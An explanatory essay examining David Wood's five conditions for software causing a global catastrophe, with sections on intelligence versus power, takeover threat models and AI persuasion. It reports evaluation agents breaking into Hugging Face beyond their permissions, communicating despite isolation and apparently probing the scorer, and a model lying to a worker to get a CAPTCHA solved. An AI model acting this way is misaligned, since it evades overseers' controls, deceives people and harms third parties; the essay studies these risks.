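# The Conditions Under Which Software Could Cause a Global Catastrophe

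## The five conditions and the argument behind them

The futurist David Wood asked in *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* (2023) whether people should be seriously concerned that new software might cause a global catastrophe. Wood chairs London Futurists and in 1998 co-founded Symbian, which made software for early smartphones. People had long debated the question, mostly as one about artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the debate was about whether machines can think, understand or become conscious. Wood set those disputes aside and listed the minimum conditions software would have to meet before it could cause such a catastrophe.

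He arrived at five conditions, all of them describing one and the same system:

1. It can influence what happens in the real world, directly or indirectly, for instance by putting psychological pressure on people.
2. It has access, directly or indirectly, to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm people.
3. It operates in ways that people might fail to understand or anticipate.
4. It can anticipate the countermeasures people might take against it, and can work out and carry out responses to them.
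5. It can act quickly enough, or stealthily enough, that people do not switch it off or reconfigure it before the damage is catastrophic.

He says the conditions do not require the software to be sentient or to fit any academic model of what it means to understand a language. They also do not require its abilities to increase suddenly in a "fast take-off", or computer chips to keep improving at their old rate.

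### A false premise and a missing condition

Those exclusions are a response to a kind of objection that Wood thinks keeps leading the debate astray. A critic says that the argument for concern assumes X, shows that X is doubtful or false, and concludes that the concern can be dismissed. One example, which Wood says used to be more common, involves Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. The critic says that the argument for concern assumes three more decades of doubling, and that nobody need worry because the doubling is slowing down. Two other examples depend on definitions. In one, the critic says that deep learning systems, the programs behind today's chatbots, pose no danger because they lack understanding by some definition (they are "just stochastic parrots", stringing words together by probability). In the other, the critic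 dismisses the concern because systems called "artificial intelligence" don't meet some definition of intelligence. The example Wood calls perhaps the silliest involves a well-known thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips ruins the world in pursuit of it. The critic replies that no wise designer would build such a machine, and concludes that there is no need for concern.

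Other writers have collected similar arguments. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) catalogues objections, including the claim that an AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous, along with the reply that the case for risk never relied on consciousness. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes a related argument, in which critics point out that nobody fully understands intelligence, or some particular capability, and infer that there is no need to worry.

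A critic can get every fact right and still make this logical mistake. Moore's Law may well be slowing, and that would undermine the following argument: if chips keep improving at the old rate, dangerous software will come; chips will keep improving at the old rate; therefore dangerous software will come. But the conclusion could still be true for another reason, such as better algorithms, or data centres that hold many more chips of the present kind. In general, "if X, then catastrophe" and "not X" together imply nothing about whether a catastrophe will come. To rule one out, the critic needs a different premise, that a catastrophe will come *only if* X holds.

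In the second case X is a necessary condition. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, gives the standard definitions. A is necessary for B if the absence of A guarantees the absence of B, and A is sufficient for B if the presence of A guarantees the presence of B. He illustrates them with a philosophy textbook's list of conditions for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player: the player works, the batteries are good, the earphones are plugged in, the tape is sound and has music on it, and the listener operates the controls correctly. The textbook claimed that these conditions were together sufficient. Swartz's students easily added others, such as that the listener must not be deaf, the tape must not already be at its end, and the noise in the room must not drown out the earphones. Swartz saw no practical limit to the additions.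 He also noticed that good batteries are not strictly necessary, because a Walkman can run from a wall adapter, so the necessary condition is a source of power.

Moore's Law is roughly what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called an INUS condition for a software catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) explains that an INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that would together bring about an effect, though other sets would bring it about too. Flat batteries, for example, rule out only one way of getting music. Similarly, showing that Moore's Law is ending rules out one way of getting dangerous software, but not the others.

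Refuting a bad argument for the concern is still worth something, and the dismissers deserve a bit more credit for it than Wood gives them. If that was the only argument offered, the listener goes back to what she believed before, and she may have had decent grounds for believing it. In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2008) wrote that software failures had not yet had catastrophic consequences for society and that their effect on critical infrastructure had been limited. Someone starting from that record could reasonably keep giving the concern little weight after the argument from Moore's Law failed, though she could not claim to have refuted the concern itself.

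Some dismissals do have the right form. The 2023 *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* mentions an argument that an existential disaster from AI depends on many if-then steps, so the failure of any one would prevent it. That reasoning is valid if each step is necessary, so the dispute moves to whether each one is. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out a similar argument as premises and a conclusion. According to this argument, before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and lose the ability to shut it down, and they could step in at each of these checkpoints. The psychologist Steven Pinker's shorter version, "don't build one", concerns only the first checkpoint.

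The same paper shows how a claim of necessity can become trivial. The first premise of one popular argument is that human frailty (carelessness, ignorance, malice and so on) is a necessary condition of AI posing an existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues offer a possible counterexample, in which researchers working separately each do nothing blameworthy, but their results turn out to be dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is also a frailty, but answering every counterexample this way would count all harm from any technology as human frailty, making the premise true but useless. Wood's list could have the same problem, since the first two conditions both contain the phrase "directly or indirectly". If any indirect effect counts, a web page with a recipe influences the real world, and so does nearly every other program. The conditions can separate dangerous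 software from harmless software only if each includes some measure of how far it is met.

Wood's claim about the list as a whole is also ambiguous. He calls its items the minimum conditions that would "give rise to" a catastrophe. "Minimum" suggests that each is necessary, while "give rise to" suggests that together they are sufficient. If each condition is necessary, a critic can win the argument by showing that one of them will never hold, but the critic has to show this only if the five are jointly sufficient. Wood's challenge to his opponents relies on both claims, and both are open to doubt. Fifteen days after he published the post, a reader named Nikos Helios commented that the fourth condition might not be essential, because a system could launch fifty harmful plans at once and people might be unable to fight off even one or two of them. If Helios is right, proving that software can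 never anticipate human countermeasures would not rule out a catastrophe.

### How large a catastrophe

Wood puts no figure on "global catastrophe", and the argument needs at least a rough one. The usual starting point is *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) admit that their term "lacks a sharp definition" and use it loosely for risks that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would, even if some region of the world escaped it. They deliberately leave the definition vague between these thresholds. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, took the upper threshold as the working definition. Disasters have reached that threshold many times, and Bostrom and Cirkovic's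 examples include the Black Death, the Spanish flu and the two world wars.

American law defines global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (Domestic Security), describes it as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A "catastrophic incident" is a lesser category, covering disasters that cause extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in a particular area. The Act's examples of global threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies, which would include software.

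Here, a global catastrophe means harm on the order of millions of deaths, or an equivalent worldwide collapse of essential services such as power, water and medical care. This threshold is slightly below the level that Bostrom and Cirkovic said in 2008 would clearly qualify, within the range they left open, and it counts lost services instead of lost money.

Human extinction is a far more severe outcome than a global catastrophe. The U.S. Code gives it a separate term, "existential risk", defined as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Bostrom and Cirkovic define existential risk more broadly, to include a permanent and drastic loss in the quality of life, but they too treat it as a subset of global catastrophic risks. People debating AI often confuse the two. Swoboda and colleagues found authors on both sides using "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably,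 and proposed keeping "existential" for extinction. The distinction matters because a good argument that software could never kill everyone doesn't rule out its killing five million people, and showing how it could kill five million falls far short of showing how it could cause extinction.

### Why "software"

Wood chose the word "software" over "AI" to avoid arguments about whether a program is intelligent. Nobody denies that software exists, or that it can do harm when it has bugs, when someone misconfigures or hacks it, or when its specification has gaps.

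A program stored on a disk does nothing on its own. It can hurt people when combined with the machines that run it, the data it takes in, its connections to other equipment and the permissions people have granted it. "Software system" here means the program and all of these together, and AI models in use are one kind of software system. The wider definition matters because most of the five conditions depend on the setting as much as on the code. A valve-control program in a classroom simulator fails the second condition, but the same program meets it if an engineer connects it to the valves of a chemical plant. Perrow similarly argued that although faulty code is everywhere, errors in the specification and errors by management have much worse consequences for most systems.

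### What a dismisser has to defend

Having stated the conditions, Wood hands the burden to the other side. Anyone who wants to dismiss the risk, he says, has to make the case for one or more of these claims:

1. People will carefully constrain all such software systems, perhaps with tamperproof failsafe mechanisms that are utterly reliable.
2. All such systems will remain fully within human understanding, and so will do nothing that surprises us.
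3. All such systems will fail to develop an accurate "theory of mind" (a working model of what other people believe and intend), and so will be unable to anticipate human countermeasures.
4. All such systems will, of their own accord, avoid letting people come to significant harm, whatever other goals they may have.

Two of these claims are broader than they look. The second, as Wood describes it, includes the idea that humans will merge with software and so remain in control of it. The fourth includes the idea that at least some moral principles are absolute, and that sufficiently intelligent software would discover them. Wood allows that a critic may have something else in mind, and says the critic should also be sure that all such systems will work correctly, with no bugs, configuration failures, gaps in specification or successful hacks. Each claim begins with "all" or is equivalent to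 one that does, so a single exception refutes it.

The second claim denies the third condition, and the third claim denies the fourth condition. The first claim mainly denies the fifth, though constraints that cut a system off from the world altogether would also remove the first two conditions. No claim denies those two directly, because Wood thinks existing software has already put them beyond dispute. His examples are Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities, and WannaCry, malicious software that disabled hospital equipment in 2017. The fourth claim denies none of the five conditions, so a critic who relies on it can grant a system every power on the list and still hold that the system would not use those powers to do serious harm.

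## Whether danger can be judged without judging intelligence

Wood doesn't mention intelligence in any of his conditions, but they may still seem to require it. A system that can influence the world, reach the means of hurting people and stay ahead of anyone trying to stop it sounds intelligent. Whether it must be depends on what "intelligence" means, and people use the word for several things that don't always occur together.

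In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that the most intelligent person in the world must then be Donald Trump, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. A president can get a great deal done because of the power of his office, which is separate from his intelligence.

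### Five things the word covers

For judging danger, it helps to separate five notions:

1. *Test performance* is a system's score on a fixed set of questions or problems.
2. *Capability* is what the system can do in some task.
3. *Tools* are the programs, machines and connections it can use.
4. *Permissions* are what people have authorised it to do, especially without asking first.
5. *Power* is how far it can change its surroundings.

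Three imaginary systems show how far apart these can be.

| | Chess program | Thermostat wired to a reactor | Capable model with no connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test performance | Beats every human player | None to speak of | High in many subjects |
| Capability | Superhuman in one task | Switches a pump at a set temperature | High in many tasks |
| Tools | A screen | The reactor's coolant pump | None |
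| Permissions | To choose its next move | To switch the pump without asking | None |
| Power | Almost none off the board | Enough to wreck the reactor | None while it stays isolated |

The thermostat is the least intelligent of the three by any definition, yet it is the most dangerous. If its sensor sticks at a low reading, the pump stays off and the reactor overheats. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls this an incompetence-based hazard, because the system fails to do something people want. A competence-based hazard arises when a system succeeds at something people don't want. Measuring a system's intelligence might give some warning of competence-based hazards, but a low score doesn't rule out incompetence-based ones.

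The thermostat also shows why "power" needs a narrow definition here. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in using the word for roughly the type of thing, such as money, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. The thermostat has no power in that sense, since it can't exchange its control of the pump for anything else. But it can still destroy the reactor, and Wood's first two conditions are about such effects. General-purpose power matters more when a system has to overcome opposition.

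The isolated model is harmless for now, but its isolation could easily end. If someone follows the instructions in its output, the model affects the world through that person. An engineer could also connect it to a network in an afternoon, whereas no rewiring would enable the thermostat to write a letter. Capability is therefore worth measuring even in a system with no power to act, because it indicates what the system could do if it were given tools.

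Test performance is a poor guide to capability. Narayanan, in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, notes that models can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that an excellent IQ test score doesn't justify assuming a system has broad abilities, and that a blunder on some obvious task doesn't show that it lacks them. The second point weakens the case of critics who collect examples of chatbots failing at simple puzzles, because a system that fails at a puzzle might still be very good at finding security flaws.

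Capability is harder to separate from tools. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include other agents, language and technology. Changing the context generally changes the performance. For example, a model programs better when it can run its code and see the error messages. A claim about capability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tools, and a model's failure on a test without tools may be poor evidence of what it can do once it has access to a company's computers.

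### From intelligence to capability and power

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument similar to Wood's. They argue that the property that matters for a technology's effects is power, the ability to modify one's environment, and that people owe most of their power to tools. They therefore reject the idea of superintelligence, which ranks animals, people and, far above them, machines on a single scale of intelligence. In their view, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology, though their biology is much the same. On this account, a machine should be compared with people who use machines rather than with an unaided person, and an advance in AI often improves both sides.

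Narayanan and Kapoor replace superintelligence with capability and power, so the worry about it becomes a claim that rising capability will bring rising power. They can accept that capability will keep rising, but they deny that power has to follow. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they place many of the limits on an AI system's power outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own technical design. A hospital's rule that a doctor must sign every prescription is one such limit. They conclude that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment (the problem of giving a system the right goals), and that keeping control doesn't look particularly hard. Their suggested methods include monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and "least privilege", the security principle of giving a program only the access it needs.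 On preparedness for catastrophic risks, one of Narayanan's slides reads, "We have work to do but we're on track."

Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests partly on the claim that few real-world tasks leave much room to outperform humans. Computers far surpass people at chess because it rewards enormous amounts of calculation, and they think few real-world tasks are like that. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), reports experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's interests, so the result doesn't refute the prediction, but it suggests that there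 is more room to outperform trained persuaders than Narayanan and Kapoor assume.

Wood and the two computer scientists begin in nearly the same place, but Wood ends up worried and they end up reassured because they also assume that people will maintain the outside limits wherever it matters. Wood listed this premise first among the claims that anyone who dismisses the danger has to defend. Distinguishing capability from power doesn't establish this premise. If power comes from outside a system, careful people can withhold it, but careless people can also grant it even if the system hasn't improved. The computer scientists add in a parenthesis in their own guide that the limits *should* be external, but this recommendation doesn't show how companies behave.

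A second difficulty is that a limit can be outside a system and still depend on what the system can do. The prescription rule works because a pharmacist won't fill an unsigned prescription. A password is also outside the system, but it stops only those who can't get round it. In July 2026, agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files although they were supposed to be isolated. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Nobody had given them permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. Permissions limit a system's power only as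 far as something enforces them, and enforcement that stops a weak system may not stop a stronger one.

Permissions are still easier to change than capabilities, and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, has built a framework on that fact. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo, distinguishes a model's capabilities and behavioural tendencies, which are internal to it, from three external factors. The *deployment context* is the setting and purpose for which people use the system. Its *affordances* are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, including the tools above. Its *permissions* are what it is authorised to do.

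If a water company uses a language model to draft letters to customers, the deployment context is harmless and the other two factors matter less. If the model helps to run a treatment plant, the company has to decide whether to connect it to the chemical pumps (an affordance) and, if so, whether it may change a dose by itself or only suggest a change to an engineer (a permission). Stix and colleagues stress that an organisation can act on all three factors now, before anyone knows how to measure a model's hidden tendencies. They offer this as a complement to work on the models themselves. The Hugging Face attack shows why it can't replace that work, because the agents went beyond what their operator had allowed them to reach.

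### An argument that needs the word

Some arguments for concern do depend on intelligence, and they are open to an objection that Wood's conditions avoid. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised it in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), which examines an argument with two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Together, the premises seem to show that people could lose control to a machine with goals that are disastrous for them.

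Müller and Cannon reply that the premises use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise needs *general* intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The second needs *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. Someone with general intelligence can also ask whether an end is worth pursuing, so it is much less obvious that general intelligence can be combined with just any goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use different senses, and Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false if they use the same sense.

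A defender of the argument can answer that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system that plans and deceives better than its overseers could escape their control without considering whether its goal was good, and a system able to consider the question might still keep the goal. This is a good answer, but the defender must then show that particular abilities would be enough to defeat the overseers, and calling those abilities "intelligence" doesn't help to show it. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. In Wood's scheme, the dismissers need the broad sense of intelligence, particularly those who expect sufficiently intelligent software to discover moral principles and refrain from harm on its own.

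Philosophers also disagree about whether intelligence is one thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realism, the view that intelligence is a single capacity measurable across all systems, from pluralism, the view that it is a variety of capacities that depend on context. A pluralist has grounds to reject talk of a machine "more intelligent than humanity", since there would be no common quantity to compare. But a machine with an assortment of unrelated skills could still meet all five of Wood's conditions.

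### Baum's seven characteristics

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, carried out a full risk analysis on this basis. His subject was takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world and people can no longer shut them down. Discussions of takeover often centre on "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". Baum set both concepts aside because they describe milestones in cognition and he was interested in the catastrophe. He listed seven characteristics instead:

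1. Intelligence amplification: the system can increase its own cognitive abilities, for instance by obtaining more computing power or modifying its code.
2. Strategizing: it can plan towards distant goals in the face of intelligent opposition.
3. Social manipulation: it can get people and institutions to help it, whether or not they realise it.
4. Hacking: it can find and exploit security flaws.
5. Technology research: it can create new technologies to use against people.
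6. Economic productivity: it can earn income, or automate so much of the economy that people are no longer needed.
7. Dangerous goals: it pursues goals that would lead it to take over, with catastrophe as an aim or a by-product.

He warns that these characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover. Little research exists on what a takeover would require, and nobody has observed one. He comes closest to calling strategizing necessary, since he finds it difficult to imagine a takeover without it.

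The first six come from a list in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), so Baum dropped the concept but kept much of the list that came with it. That list reflects Bostrom's main concern, a single system that rapidly seizes control and needs abilities like hacking because nobody has given it that control. Baum also describes a gradual takeover, in which people entrust more and more of the economy and critical infrastructure to connected AI systems until they can't remove them without widespread failures. Wood's first two conditions record how much people have already granted such systems, but none of Baum's seven characteristics does.

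Baum then compared the list with the language models of the time and found large gaps. On strategizing, he cited an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with their words reversed, such as "Alice likes Bob". It offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". In hacking and scientific research, people used models as tools, but the models did not run operations by themselves. On amplification, researchers had improved one model's coding with a million model-generated practice problems, but such gains stayed within narrow domains, and progress at the frontier came from human researchers and heavy spending. Models did better at social manipulation. In one reported case, a model got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by claiming to be a person with a vision impairment. Baum thought the probability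 that these models could take over was low, perhaps very low.

That was a reasonable judgement in July 2024, but several of the findings it relied on are now out of date. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Most of these are software tasks without an opponent, so they test less than Baum meant by strategizing. But the results do show that models can now stay on track through long tasks, which GPT-4 could not.

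The agents that attacked Hugging Face did, without instructions, the kind of hacking that Baum had said models would need further abilities to do. On amplification, he had said he would be much more worried if existing models did most of the cutting-edge work of producing new ones. In 2024 he could treat the whole possibility as remote, but Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. That is well short of "most", and the figure deserves some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and people supervised the work.

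This evidence undercuts Baum's main reason for reassurance, which was that the gaps were wide. It doesn't show that any model could take over the world, and meeting all seven characteristics wouldn't prove that either. Baum had advised governments to monitor these characteristics and to be ready to take more aggressive measures if warning signs appeared. With his method, they can do so without deciding whether the models are intelligent.

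### Whether anticipation is intelligence

One objection is that Wood's fourth condition, on anticipating countermeasures, seems to require intelligence, since one way to deny that software will meet it is to argue that software will never have an accurate theory of mind. If the condition does require intelligence, the critics who doubt that machines understand people were discussing the right question.

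A chess program works through its opponent's possible replies and chooses a move that does well against the best of them. Anyone can find out how well it does this by playing against it, without first settling whether it understands chess. Anticipating an operator who is about to cut the power is far harder, since the operator has no fixed list of legal moves, but testers can still set up the situation and record what a system does. They don't have to give a yes or no answer, because a system can anticipate more or less well. A system also doesn't have to be superhuman in general to be hard to control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

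The objection is still partly right. Coping with a new countermeasure is close to what many people mean by general intelligence, and evidence that a model can't do it would bear directly on the fourth condition. Wood's approach allows for such evidence, because others can test a critic's claim that a model can't predict what its operators will do.

### Whether "software" misleads

The other objection is to Wood's choice of word. People have learned from experience that software has bugs and that programmers fix them. In *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, Boyd Kane (2025) argues that this knowledge is sound for ordinary programs but harmful when applied to AI systems such as ChatGPT. A fault in an ordinary program is a mistake in the code, which a programmer can trace step by step and correct. A trained model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, and a fault usually reflects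 the combined effect of a large part of that data. One popular dataset, FineWeb, contains about 11.25 trillion words, which Kane calculates would take a person more than 85,000 years to read. Developers can retrain a model until it stops misbehaving on the prompts they test, but they can't be sure that some other prompt won't bring the behaviour back. They also can't guarantee that a model will meet a specification written in advance.

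*AI Is Not Software* (2024) concludes for similar reasons that the label "software" is misleading. In a comment on the post, a reader objected that a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are data, and that a computer still needs software to use them. The reader would prefer to say that some intuitions about software don't hold for everything software does. The definition of a software system used here is consistent with this objection, since it includes the data with which the programs run. Whatever the definition, Wood's word prevents one misunderstanding, about consciousness and intelligence, but encourages another, because someone who hears that "software" might cause a catastrophe may well imagine a patch arriving the next morning to fix it.

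The comforting picture of ordinary software was never accurate for all of it, so giving it up is a smaller loss than it seems. Kane says in a note that his generalisations don't hold for distributed systems, code that runs in parallel, or complex interactions between software and human processes. Large networks have these features, and a fault in one may take a long time to trace. This problem existed before trained models, though they make it considerably worse.

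Kane's point matters most for the fifth condition, which mentions two ways of stopping a system in time: switching it off and reconfiguring it. Operators can't count on finding and correcting a fault in a trained model while the harm is under way. They can still disconnect a tool or withdraw a permission without knowing why the model misbehaved, as long as they notice the problem and the model can't get around the restriction.

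## Influence on the real world

Wood's first condition is that a software system can influence what happens in the real world, directly or indirectly. An output can change things outside the computer through three channels:

1. *Direct control of machines.* The program opens a valve, stops a lift or sets the rate of an infusion pump, and no person has to act in between. Stuxnet wrecked Iran's centrifuges this way.
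2. *Action through other software.* The output becomes the input of another program, for example when the system sends an email, pays an invoice or submits a change to someone else's code.
3. *Influence through people.* Someone believes the output or obeys it. Obeying doesn't require believing. A clerk may doubt that a customer owes the sum on her screen and still send the bill, because her employer's rules require it.

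A system often affects the world through several channels in turn. An email program, for example, acts through other software to reach a person, who may then operate a machine. Considering only whether a program controls machinery therefore misses much of its influence. British courts sent innocent people to prison on the basis of false figures from an accounting program that controlled no machinery.

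### The Post Office's Horizon system

In about September 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches, many of which were run by postmasters under contract. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show losses that had never happened. The first volume of the public inquiry's report (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) describes how a false loss could lead to a prison sentence.

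The Post Office treated the losses as real and held postmasters liable for them under their contracts. It suspended thousands of postmasters and ended many of their contracts. Between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted people in England and Wales, while public prosecutors brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Prosecutors presented Horizon's data as proof that money was missing and argued that only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain it. A theft conviction would probably mean prison, but a guilty plea to false accounting would probably mean a suspended or community sentence. The inquiry's chair had little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants to plead guilty to false accounting. When a defendant took that advice, no jury considered whether any money had gone missing.

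The inquiry estimated that courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon scandal* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when the inquiry reported, so most of the known victims never faced a criminal charge. Families attributed 13 suicides to Horizon's false losses, six of them by former postmasters. The chair could not definitely conclude that Horizon had caused all 13 deaths, but he did not rule out "a real possibility" that it had. At least 59 other people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

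Horizon caused all this harm without being persuasive. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that it could produce false losses, and the chair found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known it too. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as the system arrived. The false figures did so much damage because the Post Office enforced them through its contracts, investigators and lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people outside a system to limit its power, but the Post Office, which gave Horizon its power, insisted for years that the data was always accurate.

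The harm was still several orders of magnitude smaller than a global catastrophe would cause. It came from one program in one organisation and built up over more than a decade.

### Automation bias

The Post Office ignored warnings, but people also follow wrong outputs when they have had no warning and want to get the answer right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

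*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The AI product did not exist, and users might soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

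In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw the model's answers and citations and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

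The harm was concentrated in a small group of cases. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician began with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one, and the physicians abandoned the right answer in 17 of them. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases in which they thought a citation supported the system's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 in which they thought none did. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so the study doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. But it suggests that showing sources, a common remedy for unreliable answers, can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

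Other studies have found much smaller effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance in diagnosing lung disease from tissue samples, in which adopting wrong AI advice did harm in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2 per cent). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also a pathology study, found automation bias in its purest form about 7 per cent of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

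Part of the difference arises because the radiologists' scores count only the cases in which the advice was wrong, whereas the 0.2 per cent is a share of all assisted readings. A system that is rarely wrong will produce few harmful readings even if its users accept all its advice. The choice of participants also matters. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while several of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. People with expertise and a reason to care check advice better, though the mammogram experiment shows that they can still make serious mistakes.

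### Persuasion by AI systems

In those experiments, people received advice on a task they already had, but software can also change what people want to do. Wood observed in 2023 that chatbots had already influenced millions of people, some of whom were making life-changing decisions after talking to one. Those examples don't show how chatbots compare with human persuaders.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the June preprint mentioned earlier, reports four experiments that made that comparison, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group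 chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. Persuaders drawn from the general public could win only a £10 bonus, but the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
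|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to the control group. The debaters' coaching was two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They did a little better afterwards, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

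The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart. A system that aims only to persuade would therefore gain little from being truthful.

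The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

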